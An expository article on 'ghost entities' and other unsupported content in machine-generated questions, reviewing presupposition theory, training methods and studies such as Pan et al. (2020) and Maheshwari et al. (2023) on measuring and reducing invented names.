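# Ghost entities and unsupported content in generated questions

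## What it means for a question to go beyond its source

In question generation, a program reads a source document and writes a question about it. Usually, a person must be able to answer the question using only the document. *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions* (Xie, Pan and colleagues, 2020) lists the main uses: test items for course material, prompts that draw people into conversation with a dialogue system, clarifying questions such as those on FAQ pages, and large sets of questions and answers for training other models. Search engines can also store a page with questions it answers and match queries against them. Developers often include this answerability requirement in their instructions to the model. For example, in *ANAH-v2* (2024), a project that labels hallucinations in language models' answers, the prompt for the question-writing model asks for ten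 questions on a topic, each with its full answer in the reference document.

Programs break this requirement in several ways, and one constructed sentence can serve as the source document for all of them:

> The bridge in the French capital was opened by the mayor in 1931.

Suppose a program produces these questions from it:

- In what year did Mayor Ellis open the bridge?
- Why was the opening of the bridge delayed?
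- Who opened the bridge in Paris?

"Ellis" is a ghost entity, which is a named person, place, work or organisation that appears in a generated question but not in the source document. The term comes from an error analysis by Pan, Xie and colleagues (2020) in *Semantic Graphs for Generating Deep Questions*. The delay question contains no invented name, but the passage mentions no delay, so the delay is unsupported content. This wider class covers anything a question states or assumes that the source document does not back.

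"Paris" is hard to classify. The word does not occur in the passage, so a search for new names would flag it, but anyone who knows the capital of France can infer it. Under a literal reading of the definition, Paris is a ghost entity. The term is more useful if it covers only names that the document neither contains nor implies.

Unsupported content is also different from relevance and answerability, two properties that researchers often measure. A question is relevant if it is about what the document contains. It is answerable, in the wording of Xie and colleagues, if the document can answer it "without the need of external information". "How long is the bridge?" is relevant and adds nothing to the passage, but the passage does not answer it. The Ellis question adds unsupported content but can seem answerable, because a program looking for a year will return 1931 even though nothing in the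 passage connects anyone called Ellis with the bridge.

### How a question carries a claim

A question asserts nothing, but it can still contain unsupported content because it presupposes things, meaning that asking it takes them to be true. Cross and Roelofsen (2026), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*, use Belnap and Steel's definition, on which a question presupposes a statement if the question can have a correct answer only when that statement is true. Every direct answer to the Ellis question has the form "Mayor Ellis opened the bridge in [year]". If there was no Mayor Ellis, no sentence of that form is true, and the best available reply is to correct the question by saying that no such mayor opened the bridge.

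A question of the form "Why p?" presupposes that p is true, so the delay question presupposes a delay. On the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's theory, it also presupposes that some relevant reason exists. The passage would therefore have to mention both a delay and a cause, and it mentions neither.

Presuppositions are easy to miss because they survive when a statement becomes a question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives the example "It's the knave that stole the tarts". Anyone who sincerely says this is committed to the knave's having done something illegal and to the existence of a knave. In "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?" the first commitment disappears and the second stays. Names behave the same way, since using one ordinarily presupposes that its bearer exists. Hearers tend to accept what a speaker presupposes. If a speaker mentions "Fred's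 sister" to people who didn't know Fred had one, they will add her to their picture of Fred without comment, which linguists call accommodation. They can accept a mayor's surname just as easily. Students taking a test are probably even more likely to accept such details, because they expect whoever set the questions to have the facts right.

Questions that people write have failed presuppositions too. In *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?*, Kim, Pavlick and colleagues (2021) examined 100 unanswerable questions beginning with words like "who" and "what" from Natural Questions, a dataset that pairs questions with Wikipedia pages. Two annotators agreed that 30 of them were unanswerable because of a presupposition the page could not verify. One was about the stock symbol of Mars candy, a company with no publicly traded shares. Question words triggered 19 of the 30 failures, the word "the"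 triggered ten, and a verb like "discover" triggered one. Kim and colleagues did not include proper names among the triggers they studied, so they give no rate for cases like Mayor Ellis. Also, people who search for an answer usually have not read the page that might contain it, whereas a question generator has the source document as its input.

A model may answer such a question almost as confidently as it answers a sound one. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested five language models on 1,000 real questions from a Reddit forum, half of which had a false presupposition. Confidence measures taken from the models' answers separated the two halves with an area under the ROC curve between 0.50 and 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Asking directly whether the premise was sound helped only a little. Qwen2.5-7B's ratings averaged 0.93 for questions with sound premises and 0.84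 for those with false ones. These premises were false in the world at large, and a model given a short passage has an easier check to make. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a confident answer as evidence that the question was sound.

### Contradicted, unverifiable and inferred

Research on hallucination, meaning generated text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source, has a standard way of classifying these cases. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. A question about the crowd at the bridge's opening in 1950 would be intrinsic, because the passage dates the opening to 1931. Ellis and the delay are both extrinsic, because the passage neither establishes nor rules out that the mayor was called Ellis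 or that the opening was late.

Extrinsic content can also be true. If a city archive turned up a Mayor Ellis, the Ellis question would be accurate but would still go beyond its source. Ji and colleagues call agreement with the source faithfulness and agreement with the world factuality. *CREPE* (2022), the dataset behind the Reddit test, similarly separates question presuppositions that a given context cannot verify from those that are false on general knowledge. It focuses on the second kind, which it finds in about a quarter of the questions in online forums. The first kind matters more for question generation, because the document is supposed to be sufficient on its own.

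The choice of standard determines what a checker will catch. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), the instructions for auditing a model's answers distinguish "absent from reference" from "contradicted by reference" and do not count additional correct details as hallucinations. This makes sense when the reference is a single short sample answer to an open question, because a good answer may well contain more. Applied to generated questions, the same rule would let the unsupported detail about the bridge's delay through unless someone could show that the bridge had opened on time. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar, broader shift, with "hallucination" coming mostly to mean factual error as general-purpose assistants replaced systems built for one task. A tool designed to detect factual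 errors may therefore be unsuited to checking whether a question is supported by its source.

Whether the source supports "Paris" depends on how much outside knowledge the reader may use. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) counts a name as hallucinated only if a reader cannot directly infer it, in its context, from the source document. It classes hallucinated names that are correct according to world knowledge as factual hallucinations. If the reader may use the fact that Paris is the capital of France, the passage implies Paris; otherwise, Paris is a factual hallucination. Kim and colleagues took the more lenient approach with presuppositions and accepted whatever the page "either asserted or implied". Even then, two annotators judging 462 presuppositions reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.658, where 0 is chance agreement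 and 1 is complete agreement. Some of the boundary between supported and unsupported content is a matter of judgement, which affects any automatic count of unsupported content.

### How training acts on a question

Most question generators begin with supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce questions that people wrote. The model treats a question as a sequence of words (strictly tokens, which may be pieces of words) and gives each one a probability in light of the document and the words so far:

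$$P(Y \mid D) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid D, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here D is the document and Y is a question made of the words y₁ to y_T. Training raises the logarithm of this probability for the human question, one word at a time. Suppose the human question was "When did the mayor open the bridge?" Given the document and "When did the", the model is trained to put its probability on "mayor". The penalty depends only on how much probability it fails to put there, so it is the same whether the rest goes to an invented surname or a clumsy synonym.

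During training, the model predicts each word from the earlier words of a human question, but when it writes on its own, it predicts from words it has generated. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, named this mismatch exposure bias. The model has never had to continue from its own mistakes in training, yet once it has written "When did Mayor Ellis", every later word has to follow from an opening that no human wrote. Xie and colleagues use the term slightly differently, stressing that each document comes with only one of the many questions a human could have asked, so training doesn't show the model how to distribute probability among the others.

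Researchers have disagreed about how much exposure bias matters. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, borrowed a bound from imitation learning. If the model's average error per word is ε when it continues human text, its total excess error over T words of its own text lies between Tε, where mistakes do not compound, and T²ε, where they compound as badly as possible. They then had GPT-2, a small early language model, continue Wikipedia text up to a length of 512 tokens, and found that the error grew at close to the quadratic rate. Errors have far less room to compound in questions, since the human questions that Pan and colleagues worked with average about 18 tokens. A result from machine translation is more relevant to invented content. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, found that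 exposure bias was partly responsible for hallucinations on text unlike the training data.

Reinforcement learning deals with the mismatch by letting the model write a whole question and then scoring it. The score is the reward, and it can be anything a program can compute. In the policy-gradient method, which Ranzato and colleagues brought to text generation in the form of an algorithm called REINFORCE, the model samples a question Ŷ, receives the reward R(Ŷ), and adjusts itself to lower the loss

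$$L = -\left(R(\hat{Y}) - b\right)\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(\hat{y}_t \mid D, \hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_{t-1})$$

Xie and colleagues use this form, with b for the baseline. The update makes the sampled question more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if it is below, in proportion to the gap. The same gap multiplies the term for every word, so when a question scores well for its clear grammar, the update makes all its words more likely, including "Ellis".

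Reinforcement learning can only work on questions that the model samples. With a vocabulary of about 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, an untrained model would almost never produce anything worth rewarding, so Ranzato and colleagues started from a model that had already been trained with supervision. Reinforcement learning therefore starts with whatever habits the model learned in that training, including inventing names.

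Later work commonly uses two refinements. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), as described in *Learning Without Critics?* (2025), clips the ratio between new and old probabilities to keep each update small, and takes its baseline from a second trained network, the critic. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no critic. It samples several outputs for the same input and, in the formula given in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

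In a made-up example using the bridge questions, the reward is a reading program's confidence that it has found an answer in the passage. The Ellis question scores 0.9, the Paris question 0.7 and the delay question 0.2, so the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.29. GRPO then pushes the Ellis question up with a weight of about 1.0 and the Paris question up with 0.3, and pushes the delay question down with 1.4. The Ellis question scores high because the passage contains its answer, 1931, while the delay question scores low because the program found no cause for the delay. If the Ellis question had said "the mayor" instead of "Mayor Ellis" and still scored 0.9, it would have received the same push. The update therefore doesn't discourage the invented name, because it only discourages what lowers the reward.

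## The error analysis that named ghost entities (Pan et al., 2020)

Before 2020, researchers mostly trained question generators on SQuAD, a dataset in which more than 80% of the questions concern a single sentence. Pan and colleagues wanted to generate what they called deep questions, which require combining several facts. One of their examples asks whether Pago Pago International Airport and Hoonah Airport are both on American territory. To answer it, a reader has to find out where each airport is and compare the locations.

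Pan and colleagues trained their model on HotpotQA, a set of about 100,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote so that each one needs facts from separate Wikipedia articles. The model receives the text and the answer, and has to write the question. The software that analysed the text's grammar worked poorly on long documents, so the researchers kept only the sentences that held the evidence or overlapped with the human question. These passages should usually contain every name in the human question, so a model rarely needed a name from anywhere else. The training set had 90,440 examples and the evaluation set had 6,072.

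Pan et al. then sorted the errors of three models. The first, S2sa-at-mp-gsa (2018), takes a whole paragraph as input and uses self-attention to relate distant words. The second, CGC-QG (2019), selects the words of the passage to use before it writes the question, based on features such as part of speech and type of name. The third, their own, turns the passage into a graph whose nodes are words and phrases, with links between nodes that are grammatically related and between similar nodes in different sentences. It is trained to write questions and, at the same time, to predict which nodes a human question would draw on.

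### How a model that copies can still invent a name

Models of this kind can copy words from the passage, which should make invented names rare. In the semantic-graph model, each word of the question comes about in three steps:

1. The model spreads its attention over the words of the passage, giving each a weight, and combines them into a summary of what is relevant at that point.
2. From this summary, its own internal state and the previous word, it computes a copying probability between 0 and 1.
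3. It uses that probability as a soft switch between copying a word from the passage and drawing one from a fixed vocabulary.

The usual way to combine the two routes is

$$P(w) = (1 - P_{cpy})\,P_{vocab}(w) + P_{cpy} \sum_{i:\,w_i = w} \alpha_i$$

where w is the candidate word, P_cpy is the copying probability, P_vocab is the model's distribution over its vocabulary, and α_i is the attention weight on the i-th word of the passage. The model needs the vocabulary because words like "when" and "which" often do not occur in the passage. But the vocabulary can also contain common names. If a name is absent from the passage, the second term is zero and all of the name's probability comes from the first.

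Pan and colleagues illustrate ghost entities with this question: "When was the video game on which Michael Gelling plays Dr. Promoter?" The human question is the same except that it names Drew Gelling. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model has written "on which" and puts 0.7 of its attention on "Drew". Its vocabulary doesn't include "Drew", but it gives "Michael" a probability of 0.5. With a copying probability of 0.6, "Drew" gets 0.42 and "Michael" gets 0.20, so the model will probably write the right name. If the copying probability falls to 0.3, "Drew" gets 0.21 and "Michael" gets 0.35. A rare surname like "Gelling" is unlikely to be in the vocabulary, so the model has to copy it, which would explain why a wrong first name appears beside a correct surname.

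The model could also have combined two people's names. It copies one word at a time, so if the passage mentioned someone else named Michael, the model could have joined his first name to Gelling's surname. Pan and colleagues print the two questions without the passage, so either explanation is possible. If the passage did contain both names, a program that looked up each word separately would find "Michael" and "Gelling" and miss the ghost entity.

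The standard automatic scores were little help with errors like this. BLEU-4, the main one at the time, measures how many of a generated question's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences also occur in the human question. The Gelling question is about a man who isn't in the passage, yet it shares 11 of its 12 words with the human version and would score about 73 out of 100 on its own. The semantic-graph model had the highest BLEU-4 of all the models compared, at 15.53 over the whole test set.

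### What the error counts show

To see what the scores missed, Pan and colleagues checked a sample of each model's questions by hand. They sorted the faults into five types:

| Category | Meaning | S2sa-at-mp-gsa | CGC-QG | Semantic graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No fault in the question itself | 56.5% | 52.9% | 67.4% |
| Semantic error | Faulty logic or common sense | 17.7% | 26.4% | 8.3% |
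| Answer revealing | The question gives away its answer | 2.1% | 5.7% | 1.4% |
| Ghost entity | Refers to an entity not in the document | 6.8% | 0.7% | 4.9% |
| Redundant | Needless repetition | 16.3% | 14.3% | 13.9% |
| Unanswerable | None of the faults above, but the document cannot answer it | 8.2% | 18.6% | 8.3% |

CGC-QG produced by far the fewest ghost entities, but it also had the most semantic errors, the most unanswerable questions and the fewest correct ones. Pan and colleagues observed that it tended to copy irrelevant material from the passage. Its questions averaged 33.7 tokens, nearly twice the length of the human ones. In one passage, *Last One Picked* is an album by the band Superchic[k], and a song called "Na Na" appeared in a Disney film. CGC-QG generated a question about which 2004 film *Last One Picked* was the second studio album by, and the question also listed the film's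 director, two producers and studio. Every name in it comes from the passage, but the question makes no sense because it attributes the album to a film instead of a band.

A model can thus avoid ghost entities by copying heavily and still write bad questions. General quality ratings can also fail to reflect how often models produce ghost entities. In a separate test, three people rated 300 questions from each model from 1 to 5 for relevance, which included whether the passage could answer the question. S2sa-at-mp-gsa and CGC-QG both averaged 4.15, although S2sa-at-mp-gsa had about ten times as many ghost entities in the error analysis.

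The semantic graph reduced semantic errors much more than ghost entities. Semantic errors fell from 17.7% with S2sa-at-mp-gsa to 8.3%, while ghost entities fell from 6.8% to 4.9%. A plausible explanation is that the graph represents how things in the passage relate to each other, which should help the model avoid nonsensical combinations, but the model can still draw a name from its vocabulary. Pan and colleagues did not discuss ghost entities beyond the definition and example. They singled out semantic errors, redundancy and unanswerable questions as the noticeable faults, though Xie and colleagues later called ghost entities a major source of error.

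Pan and colleagues do not state how many questions they checked, but the sample sizes can be tentatively inferred from the percentages. All of CGC-QG's percentages match whole numbers of questions out of 140, all of the semantic-graph model's match whole numbers out of 144, and nearly all of S2sa-at-mp-gsa's match whole numbers out of 147. If those were the sample sizes, there was one ghost entity for CGC-QG, seven for the semantic-graph model and ten for S2sa-at-mp-gsa. The difference between one and ten is unlikely to be luck, but the difference between seven and ten easily could be, so the table is weak evidence that the semantic graph reduced ghost entities at all. The samples could also have been multiples of these sizes, which would make the evidence somewhat stronger.

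The columns also add up to more than 100%, reaching 107.6% for S2sa-at-mp-gsa, 118.6% for CGC-QG and 104.2% for the semantic-graph model, so some questions must appear in more than one row. The most likely overlap is between "correct" and "unanswerable", because Pan and colleagues describe an unanswerable question as "correct itself but cannot be answered by the passage". The excess over 100% is never larger than the unanswerable share, which fits this explanation. If it is right, only about 34% of CGC-QG's questions were both well formed and answerable, against about 63% for the semantic-graph model. Questions with several faults could also produce the excess, and the correct explanation can't be determined from the published table.

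All three models learned by supervised training alone, so reinforcement learning cannot have caused these ghost entities. Two of the three models still invented names in about 5% to 7% of their questions, so finding ghost entities after reinforcement learning does not show that the reward produced them. To show that, a researcher would have to compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

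### How researchers check newer multi-hop question writers

Questions that combine several facts are now usually called multi-hop questions, and many programs that write them use large language models. Recent evaluations check whether the source supports the content of such questions, but they define unsupported content in different ways and don't count ghost entities separately, so their figures are not directly comparable with those from 2020.

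The closest equivalent is in Zhao and Li's *RUBY* (2025). Their system receives a set of passages, an answer, a name the question must include, a statement of what the question should ask and an outline of its reasoning steps. They call this task multi-constraint multi-hop question generation, or MCHQG. A language model first puts the passages in order and drafts a skeleton of the question. A smaller model then writes a simple question and answer for each step, and another combines them into one multi-hop question.

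Zhao and Li tested RUBY on MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions need two to four steps, and used Llama-3.1-70B to judge whether the key content of each question was "fully derived from the passages". RUBY scored highest, but more than a quarter of its questions failed. Its pass rate was 71.7%, compared with 71.0% for a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, 69.5% for Mistral-7B and 60.6% for BART-base, a much smaller and older model.

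That failure rate is far higher than the 2020 ghost entity rates, but the judge checked for any unsupported key content, which includes much more than names. It may also have been too strict. Zhao and Li report no pass rate for the human questions, some of which also go beyond their sources. One asks when public health started in a certain country, meaning the United States, and the expected answer is 1798, but the passage gives that as the year the United States Public Health Service was founded. The prompt also showed the judge the human question as an example with full marks, so the judge may have penalised some questions just for differing from it.

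Zhao and Li also measured "entity consistency", which checks only that the required name appears in the question. It doesn't detect ghost entities, since a question with the required name and three invented ones would pass. BART-base scored highest of all the models, at 93.7%, even though almost 40% of its questions failed the judge's test of support.

A different check compares each generated question with the human one. In *KGP-QG* (July 2026), Mahamud and Chali fine-tuned BART-base and T5-base on HotpotQA, adding to each prompt a list of facts that a program had extracted from the text. They converted the generated and human questions into vectors representing their meaning, and marked a generated question as a likely hallucination if its cosine similarity to the human one was below 0.5. This flagged 14.1% of 13,788 questions for BART-base and 16.9% for T5-base. They concluded that their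 approach had reduced hallucinations, but they don't report these percentages for the same models without the added facts.

The method also doesn't check questions against the source, so it can flag a well-supported question simply because the human annotator asked about something else. It would probably fail to flag the Gelling question, which differs from the human question by one word. The percentages are a better measure of how often the generated questions departed from the human ones than of how often they contained invented content.

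Elshabrawy, Dass and Goel (2026), in *Constructing Evaluation Datasets for Procedural Reasoning*, did check generated questions and answers against the source. They generated 690 question-answer pairs about procedures taught in a university course on artificial intelligence. For each topic they had a lecture transcript and a structured outline of the procedure's goals, steps and concepts, but treated only the outline as valid evidence. A language model judged whether the outline supported each pair and had to name the supporting entries. A program then confirmed that those entries existed.

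The best results came from generating questions from the outline and using the transcript only for wording. Of the 230 pairs produced this way, 96.5% were grounded and the other eight were partly grounded. When the model could draw on both texts more freely, it tended to add details found only in the transcript to its questions and answers. This resembles the problem with the copy mechanism, because the model had a second source of material and nothing reliably kept that material out.

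The 96.5% figure mainly concerns answers. Elshabrawy and colleagues define an unsupported pair as one whose answer lacks backing in the outline, so a pair with a sound answer and an invented name in the question might still pass. They checked separately for questions that rely on hidden context, such as a reference to "the example" or to an earlier step that the question never states. These questions are one reason the share of usable pairs was lower, at 92.6%. The program that confirmed the entries could not determine whether they were enough to support the answer, so the result still depends on the language model's judgement.

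People still do some of this checking. *VAKRA* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that must combine software tools with document search, cites earlier findings that automatically generated queries often contain "hallucinated constraints", a form of unsupported content. Annotators for the benchmark examined 60 questions from each of two sets and rated 87% of one and 96% of the other as high quality, agreeing with each other 77% and 90% of the time. They rated overall quality, including whether a question needed coherent reasoning over several steps, so the results give no separate rate for invented details. The samples are also small for estimating that rate, since 60 questions would contain about three ghost entities at the semantic-graph model's rate of 4.9%.

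## Invented names learned from training questions (Maheshwari et al., 2023)

Training on HotpotQA did little to teach models to invent names, because the passages usually contained every name in the human question. In other training sets, the source text can lack some of those names. ELI5, for example, is a large collection of questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". To train a question generator on it, researchers reverse the pairs, so that the answer becomes the source document and the model learns to write the question. But people answering on a forum don't need to repeat the names in the question, since their readers have just seen them.

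*Open-World Factually Consistent Question Generation* (Maheshwari et al., 2023) includes an example in which the human-written question is "How can the U.S. tax system be reformed?" The answer proposes letting people deduct their savings from their taxable income, and it mentions dollars, bonds and IRA accounts. It never mentions the U.S., although a reader who knows that IRAs are American retirement accounts could infer it. Supervised training on this pair still raises the probability of "U.S." After enough pairs like this, a model can learn to add a name that suits the topic, whether or not the document supports it.

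Maheshwari and colleagues trained PEGASUS, a language model designed for summarisation, on 150,000 ELI5 pairs, and it learned to generate questions containing names that weren't in the passage. For a test passage about a president of South Korea who came under the influence of a cult, it generated "What did Kim Jong Un do wrong?", naming the leader of North Korea. For another passage, which explains that there is no established process for removing a mayor, it generated "Why hasn't the mayor of Chicago been fired yet?", although the passage doesn't mention any city.

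### How often the model added a name

To measure the problem, Maheshwari and colleagues used the wrong-entity percentage:

$$P_{wne} = 100 \times \frac{N_{wne}}{N_{hne}}$$

Here N_hne is the number of generated questions that contain a named entity, and N_wne is the number that contain one absent from the source document. PEGASUS scored 42.8% on 10,000 ELI5 test passages. That percentage covers only the questions that contain a named entity, which made up 26.7% of the total, so about 11% of all its questions (0.267 × 0.428) contained an unsupported one.

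This is higher than the 5% to 7% that Pan and colleagues found by hand in two of their models, but the two counts include different things. The name detector, from the software library spaCy, also picks out numbers, dates and sums of money. In the tax example, it even marked the "One" in "One way would be".

The training questions can't be the whole explanation either. BART, another pretrained model, was trained on the same pairs and added an unsupported name in only about 6% of its questions.

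### Replacing the names and choosing among candidates

The remedy relies on de-lexicalisation, which means replacing particular words with stand-ins so that a model cannot learn to produce them. It works as follows:

1. A program finds the names in each training question and checks whether they occur in the source document.
2. It replaces any name that doesn't with a rare word, meaning one that occurs only two to five times in the training data. The tax question becomes "How can the aster tax system be reformed?" Supported names and the source document stay as they are.
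3. The model trains on the altered questions in the usual way.
4. When it writes a question for a new document, it produces its five most probable candidates.
5. A program keeps the candidates whose names all occur in the document and picks the one with the lowest perplexity. If no candidate passes, it picks the one with the lowest perplexity out of all five.

Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a piece of text:

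$$\text{PPL}(Y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

This formula does not include the source document D, so low perplexity indicates fluent wording but does not show whether the document supports the question.

The replacement works because "aster" has nothing to do with taxes, so the model no longer learns to write "U.S." when a text is about bonds. But it could learn to write "aster" wherever it would have written an unsupported name. Maheshwari and colleagues count an output as hallucinated if it contains a stand-in with no name to restore, but they don't explain how this rule applies to ordinary words. If the name detector failed to recognise "aster" as a name, a question containing it could count as having no name. Choosing by perplexity should remove many of these questions, since "the aster tax system" is an unlikely phrase.

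### What each half of the remedy achieved

With both halves in place, the published wrong-entity percentage fell from 42.8% to 0.67% on ELI5 and from 46.6% to 7.3% on Natural Questions. These drops are overstated, because the results with five candidates appear to use a different denominator. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, the published figure is 0.1131%, which is exactly one in 884, the size of the whole test set. Only 48 of the generated questions contained a name, so one error would be 2.1%. The figures for the other test sets fit the same explanation.

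The table puts both sets of results on the original basis, with the number of questions containing an unsupported name out of those containing any name:

| Test set | Questions | Ordinary training | Rare word and five candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELI5 | 10,000 | 1,142 of 2,668 (42.8%) | 67 of 1,843 (3.6%) |
| AskEconomics | 10,067 | 1,455 of 3,666 (39.7%) | 69 of 2,670 (2.6%) |
| Natural Questions | 5,000 | 1,681 of 3,611 (46.6%) | 366 of 2,980 (12.3%) |
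| MS Marco | 1,043 | 133 of 323 (41.2%) | 7 of 223 (3.1%) |
| SciQ | 884 | 32 of 89 (36.0%) | 1 of 48 (2.1%) |
| AskLegal | 98 | 12 of 29 (41.4%) | 1 of 18 (5.6%) |

The number of questions with unsupported names fell by 94% on ELI5 and by 78% on Natural Questions, even though the model had trained only on ELI5. Maheshwari and colleagues argue that moving to a new kind of text makes invented names more common. Their results for PEGASUS give this claim little support, since under ordinary training the wrong-entity percentage was lower on four of the five other test sets than on ELI5.

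Replacing names in the training questions with a rare word was clearly more effective than choosing among five candidates. On ELI5, the rare word alone left 197 questions with unsupported names and the five candidates alone left 516, compared with 1,142 for neither. The published rates, 10.1% for the rare word alone and 5.2% for five candidates alone, give the opposite ranking because of the change of denominator.

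Maheshwari and colleagues replaced the unsupported names in the ELI5 training questions and kept the model, the source documents and the number of examples the same. This removed 83% of the errors. The result is also the best evidence that the model learned to invent names from those questions, although the researchers don't report how many of them contain unsupported names.

Choosing among candidates helped less because the five candidates tend to contain unsupported names together. If each had an independent 11% chance of containing one, all five would do so for fewer than one document in 10,000, but this seems to have happened for 516 documents. The most probable candidates often differ by only a few words, so a wrong name in one is likely to be in the others.

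### How much the name check can show

Some of the improvement comes from how Maheshwari and colleagues measured it. They select candidate questions with the same kind of check they use to score the results, so a selected question that passes the check can't count as an error, even if something else is wrong with it.

Comparing the generated names with those in the human questions is a more independent test. It uses an F1 score, which combines the share of generated names that match human ones with the share of human names that the model reproduced. On ELI5, this score rose from 0.39 to 0.48, and the rare word alone accounted for nearly all of the increase. The test is imperfect because some of the human names are also unsupported.

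The model could also have improved its score by avoiding names, and the share of questions containing any name did fall on ELI5, from 26.7% to 18.4%. But the number of questions whose names were all supported rose from 1,526 to 1,776 on ELI5 and from 1,930 to 2,614 on Natural Questions, so the names the model dropped were mostly unsupported. Dropping a name often did no harm, as when the Chicago question became "Why hasn't the mayor been fired yet?"

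The check also doesn't detect unsupported content that isn't a name, which is a more serious limitation. For the South Korean passage, the improved model generated a question about why people had voted out the president, although the passage says only that they got upset. Another passage explains that managing the food supply mattered during the Cold War in case of an attack. The improved model generated the question "What was the importance of having a well-stocked army?", but the passage doesn't mention an army. Maheshwari and colleagues report no human evaluation, so it isn't clear how often this happens or whether the remedy made it more or less common.

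### Placeholders and required names

Maheshwari and colleagues also tried replacing every name, in both the document and the question, with a numbered placeholder that a program would later turn back into the name. This worked much less well. The tax passage contains entities 0 to 4, so "U.S." in the question becomes "Name 5", which matches nothing in the passage, and the model still learns to refer to things outside the document. With placeholders, the wrong-entity percentage on ELI5 was 35.4% for PEGASUS, and for BART it rose from 26.1% under ordinary training to 77.4%.

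Another version replaced each unsupported name in the question with the placeholder of a random entity from the document. This lowered the figure for PEGASUS to 17.9% but produced some strange training questions. In one, "U.S." became "Name 3", the placeholder for 55,000, so the model learned from a question about reforming "the 55,000 tax system". The model also matched the names in human questions less well than after ordinary training, with an F1 score of 0.32. Checking whether each name occurs in the document cannot detect this problem, because the wrong name does occur there.

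Other researchers have used placeholders to deal with rare names. Emerson and Chali (2023), in *Multi-hop Question Generation without Supporting Fact Information*, trained a model on HotpotQA. Its fixed vocabulary lacked many of the names in the passages, so they replaced each word of a name with its own placeholder ("Taylor Swift" became "person 1" and "person 2") and restored the words afterwards. Three people rated the relevance of the model's questions at 3.94 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.34 for an earlier system. Emerson and Chali did not count invented names, and a model using these placeholders could still combine one person's first name with another's surname.

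Researchers can also push a model towards using particular names from the source. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did this in *CQG* to stop models from writing simple questions that ignore half of the evidence. Their system first picks out the names in the passages that a multi-hop question should mention. It then flags each word of the source as not required, required but not yet written, or already written. The decoder, the part of the model that writes the question, receives the updated flags at every step. In training, the question ends only once it contains all the required names, so the model learns to keep going until it has used them.

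On HotpotQA this raised BLEU-4 to 25.09, from 20.02 for the best earlier model, and the generated questions included more of the names found in the human-written ones. But requiring the model to mention two bands does not stop it from adding a third, and Fei and colleagues did not measure how often it added names from outside the passages.

### Copying whole names

Copying is a more direct way to keep names tied to the source. The 2020 models copied one word at a time, which may be how "Michael Gelling" came about. Xiao and Carenini (2022), in *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency*, made a summarisation model copy each name as a unit. At every step, the model computes a score for each word in its vocabulary and for each name in the source document, and combines them as

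$$P = \text{softmax}\left(\left[(1 - p)\,o^{g},\; p\,o^{c}\right]\right)$$

where o^g holds the scores for vocabulary words, o^c holds the scores for source names, and p is the copying probability. Even when p is 1, the vocabulary words have a score of 0 and not a probability of 0, so the model can still write a name that isn't in the source.

Maheshwari and colleagues tested SpanCopy on question generation with PEGASUS as the base model. On ELI5, its wrong-entity percentage was 27.1%, compared with 42.8% for ordinary training and 10.1% for the rare-word method. The 10.1% is the fair comparison for the rare-word method because, like SpanCopy's result, it did not involve choosing among candidates. On Natural Questions, SpanCopy's percentage was 68.2%, worse than ordinary training. However, its word overlap with the human questions also fell by more than half, so it may have failed in a more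 basic way.

Xiao and Carenini's results suggest why copying has a limited effect. One of their datasets was XSum, which pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Only 39.9% of the names in the human summaries occur in the articles. PEGASUS learned to write summaries with a similar share, 41.2%, and SpanCopy raised it only to 41.9%. Xiao and Carenini then repeated the experiment using only pairs in which the article contained every name in the summary. The share rose to 77.3% for PEGASUS and 84.3% for SpanCopy. The test articles changed as well as the training data, but the share differed far more between the datasets than between the models.

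### What later work found about noisy training texts

The training data can also supply the specific names that a model adds. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* compared two models that fill in missing names, one trained on XSum and the other on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Many of the true but unsupported names in XSum summaries had a high probability only under the model trained on XSum, which suggests that the summariser learned them from that dataset. "Kim Jong Un" may also come from the training data, if the ELI5 questions about Korean leaders are often about him.

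In *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, Flores and Cohan (2024) checked the names in human-written texts from five summarisation and simplification datasets. Of 100 texts from each, 83 in XSum and 74 in the CNN and Daily Mail set contained an unsupported entity, compared with 14 in ASSET, a set of simplified sentences. After ordinary training, BART's outputs had similar rates: 76.9%, 68.1% and 17.0%. In a set of medical reviews, many human summaries gave the date up to which the evidence was current, although the input didn't contain that date. Models trained on them learned to add the same sentence with an invented date.

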